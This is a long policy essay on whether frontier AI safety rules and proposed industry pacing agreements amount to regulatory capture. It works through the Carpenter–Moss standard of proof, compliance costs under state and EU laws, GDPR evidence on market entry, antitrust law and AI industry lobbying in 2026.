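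Capture also comes in degrees, and the right remedy depends on the degree. Suppose a safety rule prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion to follow, a net gain of $6 billion. If industry pressure opens loopholes and the rule now prevents only $7 billion of harm, the public still gains $3 billion. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the loopholes reduce the harm prevented to $3 billion, the rule costs more than it is worth, which they call strong capture. The public would be better off with the rule scrapped or entirely replaced only if capture is strong. Stigler's followers often went from evidence of industry influence to a call for deregulation without making this calculation.

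### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

1. **A public interest.** The accuser must say what policy would serve the public, in terms definite enough for someone to show that they are wrong.
2. **A shift.** Policy must have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. **Action and intent.** The industry must have knowingly pushed for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

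Most accusations of capture omit the last item and rely on the fact that somebody profited. Stigler himself recommended inferring the purpose of a law from its effects. The economist Roger Noll saw that this method will always find winners, because every regulation moves income from some people to others. A motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove capture either.

The first requirement is hard to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. Economists might add up gains and losses in money, while others would defer to what voters repeatedly choose. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the laws Congress has passed as one measure, so that capture means bending policy away from a statute's purpose. This is workable for an established agency but helps less with frontier AI, where the dispute is largely about which laws to pass.

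### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938, is the textbook example of capture. An airline needed the board's certificate to fly between states, and the board also controlled routes and fares. In October 1975, James Cannon, an adviser to President Gerald Ford, circulated a set of White House papers on the board's record, *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* (Cannon, 1975). The papers argued for Ford's reform bill, so they present the board at its worst. According to the papers, the board had not admitted any new trunk carriers, meaning major long-distance airlines, since its creation, and for the previous five years it had followed an unannounced policy of refusing to consider major applications for new routes.

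World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly across the country for $75 one way, far below the usual fare. The board never held a hearing on the application and dismissed it six years later as "stale".

The board plainly failed to serve the public interest if that means cheap travel and a choice of airlines. Fares were markedly lower on comparable routes within a single state, where regulation of fares and new airlines was looser. The board's failure is less clear when judged against the statute, because Congress created it to protect and promote an infant industry, partly by restricting competition. By 1975 the industry had matured, so the policy may have become harmful because circumstances had changed, rather than because the airlines had caused the policy to change. *Remembering What Regulatory Capture Looked Like* (Technology Liberation Front, 2011) quotes the historian Thomas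 McCraw, who wrote that the board froze the industry in its 1938 shape but found it unclear whether Congress had meant to create a cartel.

The airlines gained less than the barrier suggests. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed with extra flights, films and free drinks, and according to Cannon's papers, this used up whatever excess profits they might have made.

Evidence of the airlines' role is patchy. In 1974 a newspaper reported that the board's chairman, Robert Timm, had taken an expenses-paid trip to the Bahamas with airline executives. Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* says he had already sided with the industry so openly that executives called him the "best thing that happened since the invention of the jet engine". The airlines also defended their protection. FEE, a free-market foundation, cites an industry spokesman who wanted more freedom over prices but not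 over routes. This evidence shows that the airlines had a motive and a suspiciously close relationship with Timm. But the trip came about four years after the freeze on routes began and decades after the board started turning newcomers away, so it cannot explain either policy.

Carpenter and Moss consider the board the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but they still find proof of the industry's action and intent "elusive". *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls their definition exceptionally demanding. The complaint is fair, because companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, and a test that the textbook example fails will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations of capture are now more common than missed cases. Their standard is best suited to judging what has already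 happened. Legislators designing a new agency need much less evidence to justify a precaution against capture.

The board's end also counts against the simplest version of Stigler's theory. Congress abolished the controls on routes and fares in 1978, only two years after United became the first airline to break with the industry's opposition to deregulation. In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), Levine concluded that deregulation supported a modified form of the old view that governments regulate for the public's benefit. He also concluded that bad regulation may sometimes be a mistake.

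### Three hard cases

**A company asks for a rule that also serves the public.** A frontier developer might lobby for a law requiring independent tests of every frontier model. It already pays for such tests, so the law costs it nothing extra, while each of its rivals must spend $10 million. If the tests prevent more harm than they cost, the law moves policy towards the public interest, so this is not capture, even though the developer lobbied for the law and gained from it.

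In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception.

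The verdict on the imaginary testing law would change if the developer also secured a clause exempting models already on sale. New entrants would have to pay for testing that established companies avoided on their existing models, and the public would lose protection from those older models. A law can contain both a sound requirement and a captured exemption, so it makes sense to judge each clause separately.

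**A company alleges capture to defeat a rule that binds it.** A rival that does no testing might claim that the same law favours its competitor. It could be right, but it needs the same three kinds of evidence as any other accuser. If the law would have served the public and the rival's lobbying weakens it, the rival has itself steered policy, and the result is corrosive capture.

Sacks's charge against Amodei in September 2026 fails at an earlier stage, because Amodei's proposal had not led to a binding federal rule and Anthropic therefore had no regulation to steer. The charge makes sense as a prediction that such a rule would favour Anthropic, but testing that would require the rule's text. Sacks's investments in AI are equally poor proof that his opposition is corrosive.

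**An official pressures a company to serve the official's own ends.** Stigler also wrote that the state may single out an industry to use for "alien purposes". Later economists described how politicians extract money or favours by threatening a business with regulation. This may harm the public as much as capture does, but the Carpenter–Moss definition does not cover it because the pressure comes from the official rather than the company. The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic is an example if Judge Lin was right that officials were punishing the company for its public criticism. OpenAI gained a contract within hours, but that does not prove that OpenAI caused the campaign.

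The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is harder to classify because a warning from another company, reportedly Amazon Web Services, prompted it. The warning was action by industry, but to call the order capture, a critic would also have to show that the company meant to turn policy against the public interest. It may simply have reported a real weakness. Whether the order counts as capture matters in practice because safeguards against company influence on officials do not protect companies from government pressure.

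### What a company's support proves

How strongly a company's support for a rule suggests that the rule gives it special protection depends on how often the company supports rules that don't. People often treat the support alone as an admission. Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed rules would mainly shelter established companies, and that a leading company backs 40 of those and 30 of the other 50. Of the 70 rules it backs, 40 would shelter established companies, so learning that it backs a rule raises the probability only from 50% to 57%. If it backed just 5 of the other 50, the probability would rise to 89%.

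Companies have reasons to back rules that do not protect them from competition. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would want a rule that made every developer take care, because that developer could then be careful without losing customers. Another might prefer a moderate law now to a harsh one after a disaster, or one national rule to many state ones. Some executives may believe what they say about the danger.

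Even an industry's silence about a rule can be mistaken for evidence of capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the rule might have lasted because the public liked it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

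A company's requests about the details of a rule are more informative than its general support for the rule. If it asks for a threshold just above its own size, an exemption for its existing products or a fee that only large firms can afford, and cannot explain how the change would reduce harm, the evidence of capture is much stronger. Drafts, meeting records and internal messages can then show whether officials changed the text because the company asked.

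## Whether rules for frontier AI entrench the leading companies

The most common argument that safety rules protect incumbents does not require a corrupt official or a scheming company. It rests on the cost of obeying the rules, and it has four premises:

1. Obeying a rule has a fixed cost, roughly the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. The cost therefore weighs more on small companies.
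3. It is large enough to stop some of them from entering the market.
4. The public is worse off with fewer companies in the market.

A rule that met all four conditions would entrench the leading companies even if honest officials wrote it for good reasons. A commentary on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such rules "guardrails that double as moats". Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) that regulation in the name of AI safety is at serious risk of capture. Both warnings concern a whole class of rules, but whether a particular rule protects incumbents depends on what it costs and which companies have to pay.

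### What a fixed cost does

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs each developer $5 million a year for a written safety plan, incident reports and an outside audit. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%, which may be more than its profit.

However, revenue is a poor guide to the cost of entering frontier AI. For a newcomer that spends $500 million on training a model, the same $5 million adds only 1%. Investors who will risk $500 million on a training run that may fail are unlikely to withdraw because the total has risen to $505 million. The added cost could therefore ruin a small software company but hardly matter to a company that trains frontier models, so the law's effect depends heavily on whether it covers both.

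If the law exempts every company with revenue of $500 million or less, the startup pays nothing, and neither does the newcomer with the $500 million training run if it has not yet sold much. The $50 billion company still pays 0.01% of its revenue. The burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold. At $600 million of revenue, compliance costs 0.83% of revenue, which is 83 times the largest company's share. A company with a 20% profit margin that grows from $495 million to $505 million earns an extra $2 million in profit before paying $5 million for compliance. That might tempt a slow-growing company to stay below the threshold, but a developer whose revenue doubles every year would pass through this range within months.

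Compliance costs are only partly fixed. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column for the conservative website The Patriot Post, contrasts audits, which a large company can easily afford, with product liability, which "scales with what a product does". (Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the column with only a few edits.) This overstates the difference, because testing costs rise with the number and capability of a developer's models, while liability has fixed costs such as lawyers and insurance. Losing a single lawsuit can also bankrupt a startup when a much larger company would survive the same loss. Erickson also suspects Anthropic of preferring audits to liability. But Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that regulation should not weaken existing liability and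 that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

Waiting for approval can cost a new company far more than paperwork. Suppose a newcomer has invested $2 billion in chips and staff and must wait three months for permission to release its first model. If its capital costs 10% a year, the wait costs $50 million, ten times the yearly compliance bill. An incumbent may wait just as long, but it keeps selling its earlier models. The fixed-cost argument is therefore much stronger against an approval regime, especially one without deadlines, than against a law that only requires disclosure.

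### What the present laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed general rules for frontier developers. Most of the thresholds in these rules are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Scope | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
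| New York, RAISE Act | Closely follows California's thresholds after amendment | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Very large training runs and more than $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Similar to California's, plus outside audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 |
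| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue exemption | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California's law requires any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only a developer whose revenue also exceeds $500 million, including that of companies under common ownership, must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. A draft bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury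 for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Amodei cited these exemptions in August 2026, in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That overstates the exemption. These companies are exempt from the most expensive duties, but one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has to meet the lighter ones. The lighter duties cost little compared with the training run, so the mistake does not much weaken his argument.

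The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring outside audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. This matters for the fixed-cost argument because a developer can write one safety framework and use most of it in all three states. If 20 states each required a different $5 million yearly audit, a developer would pay $100 million a year. Amodei's November essay proposes that federal law set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would keep a weak federal law from overriding stricter state laws,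 but it would also allow duplicate audits.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and startups with little revenue are exempt from the most expensive duties. The laws are therefore unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. They may also be too weak to constrain the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of $50 billion and less than the cost of a year of compliance in the example above, although a developer might face several fines and damage to its reputation.

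The European rules fit the fixed-cost argument better. A small company that develops a general-purpose model has to meet the basic duties whatever its revenue. Developers who release their models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary of training data. They lose the exemption if the model is deemed to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when more than 10²⁵ operations were used to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €50 million, the maximum is 30% of turnover, though regulators must keep fines proportionate.

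The European Commission has softened the effect on companies that adapt another company's model. Under its guidelines, a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few startups that build on a large open-weight model use close to that much.

A threshold based on computing power gets easier to cross as chips improve. Only the leaders trained models above 10²⁵ operations in 2023, but a newcomer that wants a competitive model today would easily pass that level. Unless legislators raise the threshold, a rule aimed at incumbents will gradually cover entrants too. A revenue threshold, by contrast, may exempt a dangerous model because its developer has not yet made money from it. Any exemption broad enough to protect entrants is likely to leave some risk uncovered. In a separate bill, the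 Illinois General Assembly anticipated that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Open weights and mandatory testing

Even a testing law that treated every developer alike could be harder on those who publish their models' weights. Anyone with modest resources can train a downloaded copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a serious test of an open-weight model has to measure what it can do with its safeguards removed. A closed model might pass because its developer's filters block those requests, while an equally capable open model might fail.

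The publisher also earns nothing directly when somebody else runs the model, so it has less income to pay for tests. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) criticises Amodei for ignoring this in an earlier essay that proposed mandatory outside testing and stronger protection of model weights. It argues that a frontier company with capital and compliance staff can absorb the cost but that "an open-weight publisher mostly can't". This is true of a university group or a young startup, but Meta and Alibaba have both published weights and can afford any test a government is likely to demand.

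In his reply to Baker, Amodei said that the tests Anthropic has advocated would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind the frontier, and that his preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models. He concluded that under such pacing the leading companies would lose business and their challengers, including open-weight developers, would benefit. That is probably right for a model a year behind the leaders. But he also supported testing open-weight models when they get close to the frontier, which is when they start to take customers from Anthropic. They are also most likely to have dangerous capabilities at that point, so the timing is consistent with both a concern for safety and a wish to protect Anthropic from competition.

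The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposed tests to an approval process designed by drug companies and so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Making a generic's manufacturer repeat every trial would add little safety because the drug copies a medicine that regulators have already tested, but a new open-weight model is not a copy of a tested one. The comparison works better for the many small variants that companies make from an open model. If the original had already passed, a law requiring a full test of each variant would cost a lot for little benefit.

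If a government laboratory tested models for free, developers would avoid the fee, but open models would still face a stricter standard. That standard is fair if it reflects a difference in danger, since a developer cannot withdraw a model once it is published. It would be hard to defend if the law did not address comparable dangers from closed models, such as the theft of their weights.

### What data protection did to small companies

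The state laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on market entry. The best evidence from another field concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect on 25 May 2018. It applied to organisations of almost every size, including companies outside Europe that served people there. Economists could compare the same markets before and after it took effect.

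*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, about as much as when a market shared equally by two companies shifts to a 70–30 split. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

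Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. They followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share grew in important markets such as advertising and analytics. Websites the law did not cover also cut their use of suppliers.

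In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the weekly number of deals for young European technology companies fell by 17.6% relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect, and that the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Comparing the two regions removes influences that affected both equally, but it can exaggerate the total loss if investors moved their money from one to the other. If an investor puts $10 million into a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, European investment falls by $10 million and American investment rises by $10 million, so the gap widens by $20 million although the total has not changed. The paper also covers only the first few months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

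*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effects. It covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the entry of new ones fell by half in the quarters after GDPR took effect. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third, leaving aside the value of privacy. The study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, so other causes are harder to rule out than in the study of venture investment. The estimate of consumer losses also depends on assumptions about how many of the missing apps would have become popular.

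Together, these studies are good evidence that a broad rule can favour large companies even when the people who wrote it hoped for the opposite. They support the premise that such rules deter new entrants, at least in the short run. The findings apply only partly to AI, and how they apply differs from law to law.

One or two people can write an app in a few weeks, so even a small legal cost can outweigh the expected profit, whereas frontier developers have already committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The GDPR also had no exemption comparable to the $500 million one that spares small companies the states' most expensive duties. The mass exit of apps is therefore weak evidence about the effects of SB 53 or SB 315. It is more relevant to the EU's basic duties for all general-purpose models, and to any proposal that would extend testing to small developers.

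The websites' behaviour is more likely to recur. They chose suppliers knowing that they might share the blame for a supplier's breach, and large suppliers looked safer. A bank or hospital that buys AI might similarly insist on a model with an audited safety framework, even from a supplier that the law exempts. A startup would then have to pay for the audit or lose the customer. The exemption would still help the startup, but less than the text of the law suggests.

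### When fewer developers would harm the public

Competition lowers prices and gives customers an alternative if a company treats them badly. In frontier AI it also limits how much influence a few executives have over a technology that many people depend on. Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, because the best models need so much computing power, and that open weights mostly move the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. His argument is a reason to doubt that regulation is the main cause of concentration, but a further barrier could still harm customers, because losing one competitor matters far more in a market of five than in a market of a hundred.

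More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a severe accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 3.9% with four developers and 9.6% with ten. If a safety rule halves each developer's risk and all ten stay, the chance falls to 4.9%, which is close to the risk with four developers, and the public keeps the competition among ten. Real risks differ between companies, and a developer well behind the frontier probably adds less risk than a leader. But the example illustrates why a rule that makes each developer safer is usually better than one that reduces risk by driving developers away.

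Less entry often harms the public, but it may not if the extra developers would increase the pressure to release models early. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a new rival gives every company another reason to rush. A rule that deters only entrants who would have skipped basic precautions may leave the public better off, even though it reduces the number of competitors. Judging whether a rule that limits entry harms the public therefore requires some estimate of the harm it prevents.

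### Asking permission to slow down together

The strongest current case for suspecting the leading companies rests on their request for an antitrust exemption, not on fixed costs. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in autumn 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging".

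Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by explaining their reasons. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

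A court that applied the rule of reason might still refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court. A company that loses an antitrust case brought by customers pays three times their losses, or $300 million for an overcharge of $100 million.

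The subscribers' lawsuit of 18 September shows how quickly this risk can materialise. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This discourages companies from asking whether an agreement is legal, which is a bad incentive if the agreement might prevent a disaster.

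The plaintiffs are challenging an alleged private agreement among the companies to restrict competition without a law. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The complaint also does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

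Critics who call such an agreement a cartel have a sound economic point. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year improving their models, largely to keep up with one another. If all four halve that spending, each saves $10 billion and none loses customers to the others, while the public waits longer for better models. The companies would gain whether or not the danger was real, so their support is weak evidence of danger. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and argues against letting the industry police itself.

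The word "moat" fits less well. A cartel that limits only its members gives outsiders a chance to catch up, which is why cartels usually try to control outsiders too. If the four leading developers slowed down and Meta did not, Meta would gain on them. Amodei's preferred version of pacing would leave challengers alone, so it would narrow his company's lead. The suspicion becomes much stronger if the leaders ask the government to bind everyone. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Amodei did ask, in his September essay, for regulation of every American frontier company, so that none would suffer for being careful. Whether that protects incumbents depends on how far behind the frontier the rules would apply.

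Felstead compares several ways to arrange a pause, drawing on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but no company can be sure that the others will stop. If the companies sign a pact, they can verify and punish breaches, but the clauses that allow this also prove that they have restricted output. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

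A narrower agreement could leave the overall rate of progress alone and deal with specific dangers. Amodei's preferred mechanism, as Parekh summarises it, is a series of checkpoints. A model that can break out of common test environments, for example, would need certified safety properties before release. A developer could meet the condition quickly by doing better safety work, whereas a cap on training would hold back careful and careless developers alike. Several further conditions would make it harder to use such an agreement as cover for a cartel:

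- The companies publish the whole text, including the test that triggers a delay and the result that ends it.
- An independent evaluator runs the tests, and competitors never see each other's release dates, prices or customer plans.
- Any developer may join on the same terms, and the members have no power over those that stay out.
- The agreement expires after a fixed period unless the antitrust agencies review it again.

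The accord that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A promise to be audited does not in itself limit what a company may build or sell, so it carries much less antitrust risk than a promise to slow down.

Most competition experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted in November opposed a special antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously and does not give their number, so it is not a representative survey. Several recommended existing procedures, in which companies describe a plan to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission and the agency replies with its view of the legal risk. One recalled the "long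 history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said antitrust agencies should not weigh lost competition against added safety, because they lack the mandate and the expertise to do so.

That objection is hard to answer while the agreement remains private. Agency guidance would not fully protect the companies either, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. As Felstead points out, a statute ordering developers to stop at defined capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would include limits on the pace of development. Legislators would then set the thresholds instead of the companies, but the companies would have a strong incentive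 to try to influence them.

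## How AI companies have tried to shape the rules

AI companies influence rules by lobbying, funding political campaigns and advising governments. Some have tried to stop or weaken safety laws, while others have asked for stricter ones, and either can be regulatory capture. Critics of AI regulation warn mainly about rules that keep newcomers out, so it matters whether companies have pursued such rules or have more often engaged in corrosive capture by blocking or weakening rules.

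### Two studies of industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what would count as capture in American AI policy, which companies were seeking it and how. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Among the methods of influence, 15 experts mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials take up), 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The study collected informed opinions and did not observe what companies did.

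*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines company conduct reported in 100 news articles. The team drew 25 of them at random from a collection of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters. The team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025, and got 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles with certain words in their headlines, such as "regulation", "antitrust" or the name of a large company, judged 181 of them relevant and sampled 75.

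The team sorted the conduct in these articles into 27 mechanisms of capture:

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to or from the industry, or own part of it |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards without other affected groups, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
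| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, bribery, retaliation |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its risks |

Two researchers read each article separately and noted every mechanism they found, with an excerpt as evidence. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any mechanism that one of them still thought the evidence did not support. The low initial agreement suggests that applying the categories requires considerable judgment.

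The final count was 249 instances in 89 of the 100 articles. Influence on knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by elusion of law. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Movement between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. These gaps are large, so the totals depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. The Reuters set is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, because the forum articles came from people already interested in capture.

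About half of the articles also contained an argument that the team classed as a justification for capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%). National interest, which includes warnings about "falling behind" other countries and appeals to an AI race, came third, ahead of competitiveness (12%). The race argument was therefore already among the industry's main arguments well before Trump used it against Amodei.

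Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their method cannot measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms change policy. If a company complained about a bill in ten articles, the method would record ten instances of a mechanism even if legislators passed the bill anyway. It would also miss a private meeting that led legislators to drop a clause if no journalist heard of it. Some of the categories include conduct that is not necessarily capture. Breaking copyright law may do serious harm, but it doesn't in itself influence the regulator, and companies' complaints about red tape are sometimes justified. The study is best read as a catalogue of methods to look for. Showing that one of them worked requires following a particular rule from its first draft to its final form.

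### Lobbying and access in Washington

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
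| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Together these six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about one for every 1.6 members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that these three companies spent 61% more between July and September than in the same months of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, again the most of the large technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

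These lobbying totals do not show what each company asked for. Meta and Alphabet also lobby about child safety, privacy and competition, and Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) notes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* measured AI-related work alone and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders.

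Executives also have access to government that these disclosures do not cover. Zuckerberg, Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that the White House helped Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive avoid testifying to a Senate committee about child safety in July 2026. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, used to be managing partner of Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

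Access has not protected every company, though. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, run by another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The midterm elections of November 2026

The industry's election money came from two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave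 another $25 million. News reports often describe the network as OpenAI's, but the donors in these filings are the Brockmans, not the company.

Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is its main corporate supporter. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave much more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections. The New York Post put Anthropic's gifts at $40 million in two payments. Even with that condition, a gift for one purpose can free other donors' money for another.

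AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million because it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, including nonprofits, whether or not the groups spent the money on congressional races. Its publisher, Campaign Legal Center, campaigns for limits on such money.

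The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat may still have made other legislators reluctant to write AI safety laws.

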